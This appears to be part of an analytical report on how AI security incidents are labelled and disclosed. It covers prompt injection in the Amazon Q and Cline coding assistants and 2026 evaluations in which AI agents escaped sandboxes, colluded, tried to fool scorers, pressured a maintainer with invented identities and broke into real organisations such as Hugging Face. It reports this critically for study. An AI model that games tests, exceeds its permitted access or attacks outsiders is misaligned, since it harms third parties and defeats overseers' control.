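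The party that reports a vulnerability can also lose the dispute. On 26 November 2025, the security company VulnCheck assigned a new CVE to Ray because its new authentication was off by default. The CVE was rejected six days later. NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025) gives two reasons: the finding was not a valid vulnerability under "the vendor's product security model", and it conflicted with the CVE from 2023. The second reason is sound, since two numbers for one problem would confuse people. The first is hard to reconcile with the rule on insecure defaults, though Anyscale can point out that the CVE programme also defines a vulnerability partly as a violation of a security policy, and Ray's policy requires a closed network.

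A finding without a CVE cannot enter CISA's KEV catalogue, no matter how many attacks use it. If a vendor rules a report out of scope and the finder gives up, the problem may be missing from both the CVE list and the KEV catalogue.

A CVE and two documented campaigns may not be enough to get a flaw into CISA's KEV catalog. NVD's *Understanding Vulnerability Detail Pages* explains that a flaw's page has a special section if the flaw is in KEV. The page for CVE-2023-48022 had no such section in June 2026, so CISA had apparently not listed it. The most likely reason is that KEV also requires a clear remedy, and for two years the only one was to keep outsiders off the network.

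### A Ray flaw that was accepted and patched

Another flaw in Ray was listed and fixed in the usual way. NVD's *CVE-2025-62593 Detail* describes a risk to developers who used Ray as a development tool. An attacker could reach Ray through the developer's own Firefox or Safari browser because Ray's check for browser requests was too weak. GitLab lists the flaw as critical, with a score of 9.6, and gives 2.52.0 as the first safe version.

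This flaw fits Anyscale's idea of a vulnerability much better, because an outsider could have got in through the browser even if the developer had kept Ray off the internet as instructed.

According to The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch*, CISA added the flaw to KEV on 17 August 2026 and gave federal agencies until 20 August to update Ray or stop using it. By then the fix had been available for almost nine months, though attacks may have started before CISA confirmed them. Anyone relying on the KEV status of these two flaws would date the first attacks on Ray to the summer of 2026, almost three years after they began.

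The fix for the browser flaw also does not restrict access to an open dashboard. An agency that installed version 2.52.0 to comply with CISA's order but left the new authentication at its default setting would still have a cluster that accepts jobs from anyone who can reach it.

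## Amazon Q and Cline: two compromised coding assistants

In the ShadowRay campaigns, attackers broke into servers that their owners had left open to the internet. With Amazon Q and Cline, two AI coding assistants, an outsider instead got unauthorised code into an official release, which the maker delivered to customers through its own distribution channels. The Amazon Q code failed to run, while the Cline code ran but only installed a legitimate program that users had not asked for.

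### How a destructive prompt reached Amazon's customers

Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Programmers can add it as an extension to Visual Studio Code, a code editor. The extension's source code is public and outsiders can propose changes to it, but only AWS should be able to accept them.

According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), an access token in the system that builds the extension had overly broad permissions. An intruder used the token to add malicious code to the extension's public source, and the build system automatically included that code in version 1.84.0. CyberInsider reports that the security researcher Michael Bargury used public GitHub logs to date the change to 13 July 2025.

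Vulners' *CVE-2025-8217 Inert Malicious script injected into Amazon Q Developer Visual Studio Code*, a copy of the CVE record, describes code that contained a prompt for the assistant. The code ran whenever the extension started and tried to call Amazon Q's command-line tool. AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025) reported that the prompt told Amazon Q to delete the user's local files, along with cloud storage, servers and user accounts. A syntax error stopped the code before it could call the tool.

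AWSInsider's headline is a little misleading, because the intruder got in with an ordinary access token that had too many permissions, not by fooling an AI model. The assistant would have been used only at the end, to delete things.

AWS has not said how many people installed version 1.84.0. *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code* (Johnivan, 2025) says the code was briefly in a public release, and reports speculation that a working version might have endangered a million developers. That figure is an estimate of all Amazon Q users, so it is an upper limit. A developer would have lost cloud resources only if they had this version, the command-line tool and login details that allowed deletion, and if the model had followed the prompt. Even so, a company could have lost its live systems if these conditions held for a single administrator.

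AWS replaced the credentials, removed the malicious code, released version 1.85.0 and stopped distributing 1.84.0. Existing installations of 1.84.0 still contained the code, so AWS told customers to remove them, including any copies that other developers had adapted.

### A near miss for customers, a break-in for AWS

The Amazon Q incident was a near miss in the narrow sense, at least for customers. A real intruder acted without permission and AWS distributed the code, but nobody is known to have lost anything. The incident meets the NIS2 definition even though AWS's defences did nothing to prevent harm.

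According to BeyondMachines, the intruder contacted 404 Media, the news site that first reported the story, and claimed to be exposing Amazon's "AI security theater". Someone with that aim might have broken the code on purpose, but a careless attacker could have broken it by accident. Either way, the incident was not a live demonstration, because neither AWS nor its customers had agreed to a test.

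The intruder changed AWS's source code and its published product, compromising the integrity of both, so the incident was not a near miss for AWS itself.

The evidence that customers were not harmed is much stronger than in the EchoLeak case, where outsiders had to rely on whatever search Microsoft made of its own records. AWS published a digital fingerprint of version 1.84.0, so anyone with a copy can confirm that it is the right file and check whether the code runs. A syntax error should also stop the code on every machine, monitored or not. The main doubt is whether someone corrected the error in an adapted copy.

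RedGem's *Inert Malicious script injected into Amazon Q Developer Visual Studio Code* (2025) gives the CVE a base score of 5.1, or "medium". The score reflects the syntax error, and a working script that deleted files and servers would surely have scored higher. A CVE usually identifies a developer's mistake, but this one identifies code that an intruder planted.

### Cline's unanswered report

Cline is an open-source coding assistant that its makers report has been installed five million times. Most discussion of risk concerned its editor extension, but Cline also has a command-line version, which users install from npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages.

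On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers set up an AI agent to handle GitHub issues, which are bug reports and requests posted by the public. The agent used Anthropic's Claude and could run commands. Anyone with a GitHub account could start it by opening an issue, and the issue's title went straight into its instructions.

The security researcher Adnan Khan realised that an outsider could use the title for prompt injection. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) explains that the agent had no access to the tokens Cline used to publish releases, but it shared a store of temporary files with the nightly build, which did have access. An attacker who controlled the agent could tamper with those files, wait for the build to use them and steal the tokens.

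Khan tested the first step on his own copy of Cline's repository, and the agent obeyed in every attempt. This was a laboratory attack, though on a nearly exact copy of the real configuration.

The dates below come from Khan and from the company's account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), except for 28 January, which comes from *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026). *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) gives the time when the security company StepSecurity noticed the release.

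| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw through GitHub's private channel and by email |
| 8 January to 7 February | Khan tries a Cline developer, the chief executive and the security address; he gets only a ticket number |
| 28 January | An unknown user opens an issue containing planted instructions on Cline's real repository |
| 31 January to 3 February | Nightly builds fail in a way that suggests tampering |
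| 9 February | Khan publishes; within 30 minutes Cline removes the agent and begins to replace its tokens |
| 10 February | An anonymous person tells Khan that they hold working Cline tokens; Khan passes this on |
| 11 February | Cline tells Khan that it has revoked all the old tokens |
| 17 February, 11:26 UTC | Someone uses an old npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line program |
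| 17 February, 11:40 UTC | StepSecurity flags the release as suspicious |
| 17 February, 19:23 to 19:30 UTC | Cline publishes a clean version and marks 2.3.0 as deprecated |

Cline did not deal with the report, and later told Khan that its response time had been "unacceptable". Unlike Anyscale, it did not dispute the flaw or rule it out of scope.

Cline's second failure came while it was replacing its tokens, when the team deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. Rizwan says the team checked npm's management page, which showed no active tokens because it did not list the exposed one. Cline now tests whether the old credential still works, a check that would have revealed the mistake in February.

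### Whether the intruder copied Khan

Whoever opened the issue on 28 January cannot have got the idea from Khan's article, which appeared twelve days later. But Khan had run his tests on a copy of the repository that he confirmed to Bargury had been public "until recently", and Bargury found test issues there from 2 January that anyone could have read.

Bargury's earlier note, *Raptor Finds Root Cause of Cline’s Supply-Chain Compromise*, says the text of the attack exactly matched Khan's test. Both contained an instruction to install a helper program with the same invented name, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. Khan thinks the intruder may have used Cacheract, his own free tool for this kind of tampering, because the failed builds showed its characteristic trace.

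The intruder therefore probably reused Khan's test material, but nobody has proved it. The person behind the account is unknown, and the account no longer exists. Bargury calls reuse "likely" in one place and claims high confidence in another. Grith's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* states it as fact. Aikido Security had also already publicly described the general type of flaw. Bargury investigated quickly and with an AI tool, but he relied largely on a public archive of GitHub activity, so others can check his dates.

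The link between the January issue and the February release is less certain. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* points out that nobody has publicly confirmed how the token was stolen, and Khan only presumes that the same person was responsible for both.

Cline removed the vulnerable agent on 9 February, so whoever later published version 2.3.0 needed a token that somebody had already obtained. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) therefore cannot be quite right in giving the common account that an unknown actor exploited the flaw eight days after Khan disclosed it. If the token was stolen through the nightly build, the theft almost certainly happened before Khan's article, since an attacker starting from the article would have had only half an hour, and a build would have had to run in that time. The article may still have affected when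 version 2.3.0 was published, by warning a person with a stolen token that it might soon stop working.

The intruder's motive is also unclear. Bargury believes the intruder was a bug hunter making a point, partly because the same account had tested a repository that the software company New Relic had set up for bug hunters. Even if he is right, neither Cline nor the people who installed the release had given permission.

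### What the Cline release did

In version 2.3.0, the intruder added a line that also installed OpenClaw, a popular open-source AI agent. The rest of the program was identical to the previous release.

Likhith reports about 4,000 downloads, but Grith's headline gives the figure as 4,000 compromised machines. A download may come from an automated build system or a security scanner, and one machine can download a package several times. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* includes a report from the security company Socket that puts Cline's usual npm traffic at around 90,000 downloads a week. That is about 4,300 in eight hours, so 4,000 is roughly normal for that length of time. At least some of the installations succeeded, because Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, according to The Hacker News (2026).

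Researchers disagreed about how serious this was. Likhith called OpenClaw particularly dangerous to install because it can run commands, read files and stay active in the background. Henrik Plate of Endor Labs, another security company, told The Hacker News that the impact was low, since OpenClaw is not malicious and the installation did not start its background service. Plate has the better argument about this release, because Likhith mostly describes what OpenClaw can do once it is running. The serious OpenClaw flaw that Likhith cites also affects older versions, not the latest one, which the release installed.

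Bargury questioned Cline's "low" rating and wrote that the severity was "as high as it gets". That is too strong for this release, but an attacker could have used the same token to deliver a program that stole passwords. The "low" rating fairly describes what happened to users but reflects little of how badly Cline's security had failed.

The event caused realised harm, though most of it was minor. Users ended up with software on their machines that they had not chosen, and Cline lost control of its product for eight hours. Rizwan states that nobody accessed user data. The AI Incident Database records only that Cline reported no evidence of exposure, which is safer wording because Cline cannot inspect every machine that installed the release.

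The Cline compromise is very probably record AIR-2026-0036 in the Agent Incident Registry. Kumar and colleagues don't name the product, but they describe someone using an exposed release token to publish an unauthorised version of a package. They class the record as a responsible disclosure with realised harm. Both labels can apply because the registry records how an event became public separately from the harm it caused. It also gives a flaw and its later exploitation separate records only if the exploitation has its own source and raises its own question about harm. A search for only "in the wild" attacks would therefore miss this one. Under the same rules, the Amazon Q compromise would be an in-the-wild attack without realised harm.

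### Labels that changed as facts arrived

AWS published its bulletin on 23 July and rewrote it on 25 July. The first version, which survives in a copy, is much milder than the second. Google's OSV database has two entries for Cline's release. *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) reproduces Cline's own advisory, and *MAL-2026-1380* (2026) belongs to a collection of malicious packages.

| Date | Source | Label |
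|---|---|---|
| 23 July 2025 | AWS, first text | An "attempted" code modification that affected no end users |
| 25 July 2025 | AWS, revised text | A threat actor's malicious code, distributed to customers but unable to run |
| 30 July 2025 | CVE record for Amazon Q | An "inert" malicious script of medium severity |
| 9 February 2026 | Khan | A flaw in Cline, with signs that a researcher or attacker had used it |
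| 11 February 2026 | Cline, to Khan | No unauthorised releases, and no action for users to take |
| 19 February 2026 | OSV, Cline's advisory | An "unauthorized npm publish" of low severity |
| From March 2026 | OSV, malicious packages | "Malicious code in cline" |

AWS's first statement correctly said that customers had come to no known harm, but it was wrong to call the modification "attempted", because the modification had succeeded and AWS had shipped it. A customer who read that statement could reasonably have concluded that their computer had nothing malicious on it. AWS says it learned about the token during a wider investigation, so it may not have known the full story on 23 July. It could still have written that it was checking whether the code had reached customers.

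The Cline labels became more serious for a different reason, which is that more happened. Between 9 and 17 February, the known facts fitted a near miss in the narrow sense, because somebody seemed to have tampered with the builds but Cline's audit had found no unauthorised release. Khan hoped that the lack of a malicious update meant the intruder was not an attacker. But somebody still held a working token. The Amazon Q case was more settled by the time AWS revised its bulletin, because AWS had replaced the credentials and the planted code could not run. Before calling a break-in a near miss, an investigator should establish that the intruder no longer has access.

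OSV's two entries also differ on whether the Cline release was malicious, even though the "malicious code" entry now includes Cline's statement that OpenClaw is not malicious. Both descriptions are defensible, because OpenClaw is a legitimate program but an intruder wrote the line that installed it. The label could affect how a company responds, since it might block every package on a list of malicious code but postpone dealing with anything rated low severity.

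### LMDeploy: an attack soon after publication

Security companies often cite LMDeploy, a toolkit for running AI models on a server, as evidence that attackers read advisories as quickly as defenders do. A flaw in its image loader, CVE-2026-33626, let outsiders make the server send requests to addresses on its owner's internal network. The Hacker News reported that the flaw was exploited "in the wild less than 13 hours after its public disclosure".

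The figure comes from *CVE-2026-33626* (2026), by the security company Sysdig, which counted from when GitHub added the advisory to its main listing, at 15:04 UTC on 21 April. Sysdig saw the first attack 12 hours and 31 minutes later, at 03:35 the next morning. But LMDeploy's maintainers had published the advisory on their own repository page on 18 April, about three and a half days before the attack. Sysdig says it left out the earlier date because such pages are hard to search, which is reasonable, but readers of the news report can't tell from "public disclosure" which date was used.

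The true interval could also be shorter than either figure. Sysdig set up its decoy server only after the advisory reached the main listing, so it could not have seen an attack on 19 or 20 April. It recorded the first attack on its own decoy, and other servers may have been attacked earlier.

The attacker spent eight minutes looking for cloud credentials and other services behind the server. The target was a decoy, so the incident is evidence of a real attempt, which would count as exploitation under KEV's rules, but it does not show that there was a victim. Sysdig found no public exploit code at the time, but thinks the advisory gave enough detail to build an exploit because it named the affected file and the missing check. Sysdig also suggests that AI models now help attackers turn such text into exploits, but offers no evidence that this attacker used one. A single attack on a decoy cannot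 establish how fast attackers usually move. That requires counts across many flaws, such as VulnCheck's.

### Whether Khan should have published

Khan waited 39 days and sent five messages before he published. Cline then removed the agent within half an hour. CERT/CC's default embargo would have lasted six days longer, but Khan had seen signs of exploitation, which can end an embargo early.

Continued silence would also have protected the intruder. Publication led Cline to replace the tokens for its editor extension, which it did correctly. If the anonymous emailer had obtained one of those tokens, a longer wait could have given them time to send an unauthorised update to far more people than use the command-line program.

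However, Khan published a detailed account of the whole attack, and named a free tool for its hardest step, while the agent was still running. He could not have known that Cline would react in 30 minutes after ignoring him for five weeks. Publication also gave other projects with a similar agent no time to prepare. He could first have warned users to switch off automatic updates without explaining the attack, or asked a coordination centre such as CERT/CC to contact the company, but neither step appears in his timeline.

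Even from a vague warning, a skilled attacker could probably have found the flaw, because Cline's configuration was public, and Cline might have ignored the warning as it had ignored the report. Khan could recognise the tampering in Cline's builds because he knew what traces his own tool left, and the technical detail in his article helped other defenders know what to look for.

On balance, publishing seems to have been the right decision, though Khan could have held back some of the method for a few days. Testing on a public copy was the more avoidable mistake. A private copy would have worked nearly as well, and the intruder would have had to work out the attack alone.

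LMDeploy's maintainers faced a harder version of the problem. A fixed version was available by the time Sysdig reported the attack, but everyone running LMDeploy had to install it themselves, and attackers could use the advisory against anyone who had not. Leaving out the name of the file might have gained them a little time, but not much, because in an open-source project an attacker can compare the old code with the new and see what changed. Publishing full detail is easier to justify for a flaw like Cline's, which the vendor could remove in one place.

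## The 2026 AI evaluations that reached real systems

People carried out the break-ins at Amazon Q and Cline and chose their targets. In July 2026, AI companies began to disclose break-ins in which no person had picked the victim. The companies had been testing how well their own models could hack. The models ran as agents, taking many steps without supervision, and some attacked real organisations that had never agreed to take part.

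### How testers isolate an evaluation

Developers test a model's hacking skills before release to learn which safeguards it needs. Many of these tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which testers hide a piece of secret data (the flag) on a machine and the agent has to break in and retrieve it. Testers often switch off the classifiers that block dangerous activity in the commercial product, to measure what the model can do without them. The agent then has fewer restraints than the customer's version and is under instructions to attack, so safety depends on keeping it away from every system other than its target.

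The main barrier is a sandbox, a closed environment that should keep the agent from reaching the tester's own systems and, in most tests, the internet. Testers can also tell the agent which machines are in scope and watch what it does. Agents often need to install software, which normally requires internet access, so OpenAI ran an internal package service that fetched software for them.

These barriers failed in different ways in 2026. OpenAI's agents broke through the network barrier. In exercises built by Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, the barrier was missing by mistake. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had left the internet open on purpose and had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked.

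### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

On 16 July, Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models had carried out the intrusion.

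In a technical report published on 26 August, OpenAI explains that the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, but those running on an internal research model did most of the damage. The agents used a previously unknown flaw in the package service to reach the internet. There they found Hugging Face users' login credentials, which were already public, and combined them with flaws in Hugging Face's systems.

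Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for the live site. They gained administrator-level access to one cluster of machines, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data, part of which they posted in public datasets. They also broke into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud service, although Modal says its own platform was not compromised. OpenAI later reported limited use of four accounts on outside services, Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Dubach also added up Hugging Face's daily totals and got 17,613 actions.

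OpenAI had seen earlier signs of trouble. By 26 May, agents in training runs had used the package service to get online, and an internal team noticed some of the forbidden access around that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. The package service crashed on 4 July, and the next day responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI repaired it and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, but agents found another way out a day later.

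Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes only that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and it attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". That description may fit the attack on Hugging Face, but agents had been escaping onto the internet for six weeks.

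### What the agents were after

OpenAI invited METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone found a way to exchange messages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

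The investigators and OpenAI explain the attack differently. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions online. But Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags themselves. They did not simply submit the flags, because they assumed in their written reasoning that the scoring program would check how they had obtained each one. They seem to have broken into the other company mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never built such a check.

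The difference matters for prevention. Keeping the answers off the internet might have been enough if the agents were only looking for answers, but it would have done little to stop agents looking for ways to fool the scorer.

OpenAI's account of why the agents turned to cheating is more convincing. In its tests, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and some of them may be impossible. The 198 tasks make up 22 per cent of ExploitGym but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded the research model for reaching a goal by a forbidden route, and that this behaviour had become more common during one training run.

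In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when run with the instructions and software that surround its commercial products. This is useful evidence that ordinary customers were at much lower risk, though OpenAI was testing its own products. These safeguards also do not protect outsiders when OpenAI runs tests without them.

The outside investigation was also limited. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI. The company set the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They could not assess OpenAI's response, and they had so much material that they relied on "often-unreliable AI agents" to read much of it. They took no payment, but they used an estimated $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's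 models. They also admit that they made some drafting decisions partly because they worried companies might stop inviting investigators. Their report is therefore good evidence of what the agents they investigated did, but not of whether OpenAI's staff should have stopped those agents sooner.

According to The Decoder, METR has since called for independent investigations that go further, with investigators able to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether a developer's planned fixes would work.

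### Anthropic's search of its own records

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that three Anthropic models had broken into the systems of three organisations. All three cases occurred in exercises built by Irregular. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

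In the first case, a fictional target had the same name as a real company. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.

In the second case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public index of Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.

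The third model, an internal research model, could not reach its fictional target, so it scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that this target was real.

Anthropic described these cases as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It mostly blamed the test set-up, arguing that the models had been told they were in a simulation and had acted accordingly. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

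Anthropic's first explanation was that the model attacked because it mistakenly believed the internet wasn't real. To test this, Anthropic reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with altered evidence. If the explanation was right, stronger signs that the internet was real should have stopped the attack. These signs made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but didn't meaningfully change its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the cases to recklessness and to reasoning biased towards continuing the task.

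The most reassuring part of the July account was that Anthropic's newest model stopped the attack on its own. But when Anthropic used the same method to rerun that transcript from various points, the model continued the attack most of the time.

The September account also describes more serious conduct in the Opus 4.7 case, in which the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. It adds a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. The first review had missed a set of transcripts, and Anthropic found this case while gathering material for METR. METR has agreed to investigate all four cases. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

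### Irregular's other clients

OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that one of its models had broken into a real website during an Irregular exercise, and had found and used credentials for the site. The site had the same name as the exercise's fictional target. This closely matches the Opus 4.7 case, and both companies may have used the same exercise, but neither names the site. Irregular found no effect beyond the site's own data, though its audit was still under way.

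OpenAI adds that Irregular told it about related incidents involving "other labs" in the same testing environment. Anthropic is presumably one of them. The notice does not name the labs or describe the incidents, so it is not evidence of what Meta's or Google's models did in Irregular's tests.

Soon after Anthropic's first disclosure, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler warned that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern". That warning still partly holds, because five of the six break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic have described happened in exercises from a single supplier. The companies' disclosures also came close together partly because the first prompted Anthropic to search for similar incidents, so the timing does not show that break-ins became more common in July.

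### Two results from the UK institute

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine comparison of two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks, across 122 runs with seven models. The agents had internet access to download tools but were allowed to attack only the simulated networks. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet between 25 and 28 July.

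In the most serious sequence, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, though it says some actions had limited effects and that in several cases only human vigilance prevented something worse.

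AISI later ran a different test on OpenAI's newest flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, before its release. The Next Web reported the results in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that others install, as in the PyTorch case.

| | Live tests in July | Simulated test of Astra |
|---|---|---|
| What AISI counted | Unsanctioned actions on the live internet | Runs in which the model completed a supply-chain attack that nobody had requested |
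| Result | 19 actions in 10 of 122 runs | 29.2% of runs for Astra, 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Targets | Real accounts, projects and people | Simulated |
| Classifiers | Off | Off |

The July figures count real events. Somebody had to review the code, and AISI had to contact the people affected. The September figures measure propensity, meaning how often a model behaves in a certain way under set conditions, and no outsider was attacked whatever the percentage.

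Turning the July count into a rate of 8 per cent and comparing it with Astra's 29.2 per cent would be misleading, because the count covers many kinds of action by several models. Seventeen of the 19 actions came from Mythos 5, in nine of its 43 runs, and the other two came from one of Sol's 35 runs. The runs also influenced one another, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and reused. A single agent's sustained effort produced most of the 19 actions.

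Astra's figure of 29 per cent also has limits. It comes from one scenario, run on a pre-release model with its classifiers off, so it does not estimate the share of customers who will see such an attack. The comparison with Sol is more informative, and suggests that the newer model was over four times as likely to do this in the same test. But that difference may not carry over to other tests. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* cites a different simulation, in which Astra had 34 serious flags for misbehaviour across 54,218 tasks and Sol had 73.

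Socket's title also shows how easily readers could confuse AISI's two results. The article makes clear that the maintainers were simulated, but the title has only the phrase "in testing", which would describe the July case equally well.

### Intent, authorisation, target and effect

The July cases do not fit the usual labels for security findings. The researchers did not control the targets, as they would in a laboratory attack, or have the owners' permission, as they would in a live demonstration. Exploitation in the wild normally involves a hostile actor, and nobody at OpenAI, Anthropic or AISI wanted to attack these organisations.

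Part of the difficulty, Pustozerova and colleagues explain, is that conventional security reporting assumes that a malicious outsider attacks a system and that the system's operator is the victim. In these cases the AI system carried out the attack, and its operator was responsible for the test. OpenAI was also a victim, since agents broke into its research infrastructure as well.

Each case is clearer when described by four separate facts. Intent is what the people and the agent were trying to achieve. Authorisation is whether the target's owner had agreed, which a tester cannot decide for the owner. Target is what the agent attacked, and effect is what happened as a result. In every case the testers intended to measure a model's abilities, so the table gives the agent's apparent aim instead.

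| Case | Agent's apparent aim | Authorisation | Target | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | To pass the test by fooling the scorer | None | Real, chosen by the agents | Private code and data copied |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | To find the flag at a company it had identified as real | None | Real company with the fictional target's name | Data downloaded and records deleted |
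| Claude Mythos 5 on PyPI | To find the flag, while describing the internet as simulated | None | Anyone who installed the package | Code ran on 15 systems, and one company's database was entered |
| Anthropic's research model | To find the flag, until it concluded the target was real | None | Real company, found by scanning | One application compromised |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | To continue a task it had been unable to abort | None | Real third parties | Break-ins, with few details published |
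| OpenAI model in Irregular's test | To find the flag, apparently mistaking the site for part of the test | None | Real website with the fictional target's name | Site exploited and its credentials used |
| AISI's live tests | To complete the cyber range | Internet use allowed, outside attacks not | Real accounts, projects and people | Limited effects, with no harm found |
| AISI's simulated test of Astra | To carry out an attack nobody had requested | Outside the exercise's scope | Simulated | None outside the test |

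Most of the cases are easier to label once these facts are separated. The break-ins at Hugging Face and at the organisations Anthropic's models attacked caused realised harm, though some of it was small. The attempt on the open-source project was a near miss in the narrow sense, because a real attack failed when a real person refused the code. The simulated test of Astra was a laboratory attack.

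The OECD's definition of an AI incident is easy to apply to these cases because it depends on harm, regardless of intent. It is less clear whether CISA's evidence test for known exploited vulnerabilities applies. The agents' actions fit its wording, but CISA presumably had human intruders in mind.

Intent is the weakest basis for a label because it is the hardest of the four to establish. According to Fortune (2026), Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face concluded from his company's records that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised in their reasoning that it was outside their task. Both can be true, and either way Hugging Face had to cut off the intruder and replace the stolen credentials. AISI says it still cannot be certain when its agent's reasoning treated the people it contacted as real.

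Intent matters when a developer is deciding how to prevent the next case. If a model attacked a real company only because it mistook the company for part of an exercise, clearer instructions may be enough. Anthropic's experiments suggest that clearer instructions would not have stopped Mythos 5.

### How long disclosure took

| Case | When it happened | When the tester discovered it | When it became public |
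|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July (Hugging Face), 21 July (OpenAI) |
| Anthropic's first three cases | From April | 24 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic's fourth case | January | August | September |
| OpenAI model in Irregular's test | Not stated | OpenAI learned of it on 29 July | 4 August |
| AISI's live tests | 25–28 July | 28 July | 4 August |

Most of the testers published within about a week of learning what had happened, but finding out usually took longer. Anthropic told the affected organisations on 27 July, about three months or more after the earliest of the first three cases. It could reach only two of them at first, and neither had noticed the intrusion. As with EchoLeak, a lack of reports from customers or other outsiders did not show that nobody had been attacked.

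Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reported that Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's team for testing dangerous capabilities, had told colleagues to remember the Hugging Face attack as "the first true AI safety incident". One of Anthropic's own models had broken into real systems six months earlier, but the company did not yet know.

### The words each organisation chose

All three organisations call these events "incidents", which is accurate but uninformative. In its notice about Irregular's test, OpenAI writes that model activity had extended "beyond their intended testing boundaries". Further down the page, it reports that a model exploited a stranger's website and used its credentials. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) uses the plainer verb "hacked", which fits what Anthropic reported without implying that anybody meant harm.

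OpenAI also changed how it described the main model in the Hugging Face attack. In July it called it an even more capable "pre-release" model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). In August it called it an internal prototype that it had never intended to release. "Pre-release" suggests that customers would soon have the model, whereas the August description suggests that they never would. In a heading in its technical report, OpenAI also described tests like ExploitGym as taking place "in a secure environment". A few pages later, the report describes how agents took control of part of that environment.

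"Misconfiguration", the word Anthropic and OpenAI use for Irregular's tests, correctly explains why the agents could reach the internet, but not why they attacked what they found there. As Anthropic learned more, its wording began to address the attacks themselves. By 31 August, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described a failure of operational security "as well as two alignment issues". Dubach argues that such changes are not a failure of public reporting if an organisation dates them and says what changed. Anthropic's September account meets that standard, since it quotes the company's earlier position and explains why that position was wrong.

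AISI was right to say that its agents had not escaped from a sandbox, since it had given them internet access. Its claim that the incident happened "in a controlled evaluation" is harder to accept. Willison was surprised that AISI had not limited the agents' use of the network. Since the classifiers were also off, he found it "entirely unsurprising" that the agents attacked real targets. AISI accepts much of this criticism. It says it did not reconsider open internet access quickly enough as models improved, and it is now adding network controls and live monitoring.

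AISI also stresses that the public cannot buy these models in the configurations it tested. That is less reassuring than it sounds for Mythos 5, because Anthropic supplies that model to invited organisations for defensive security work without the classifiers built into its generally available counterpart, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

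## The Agent Incident Registry: counting demonstrations and harm

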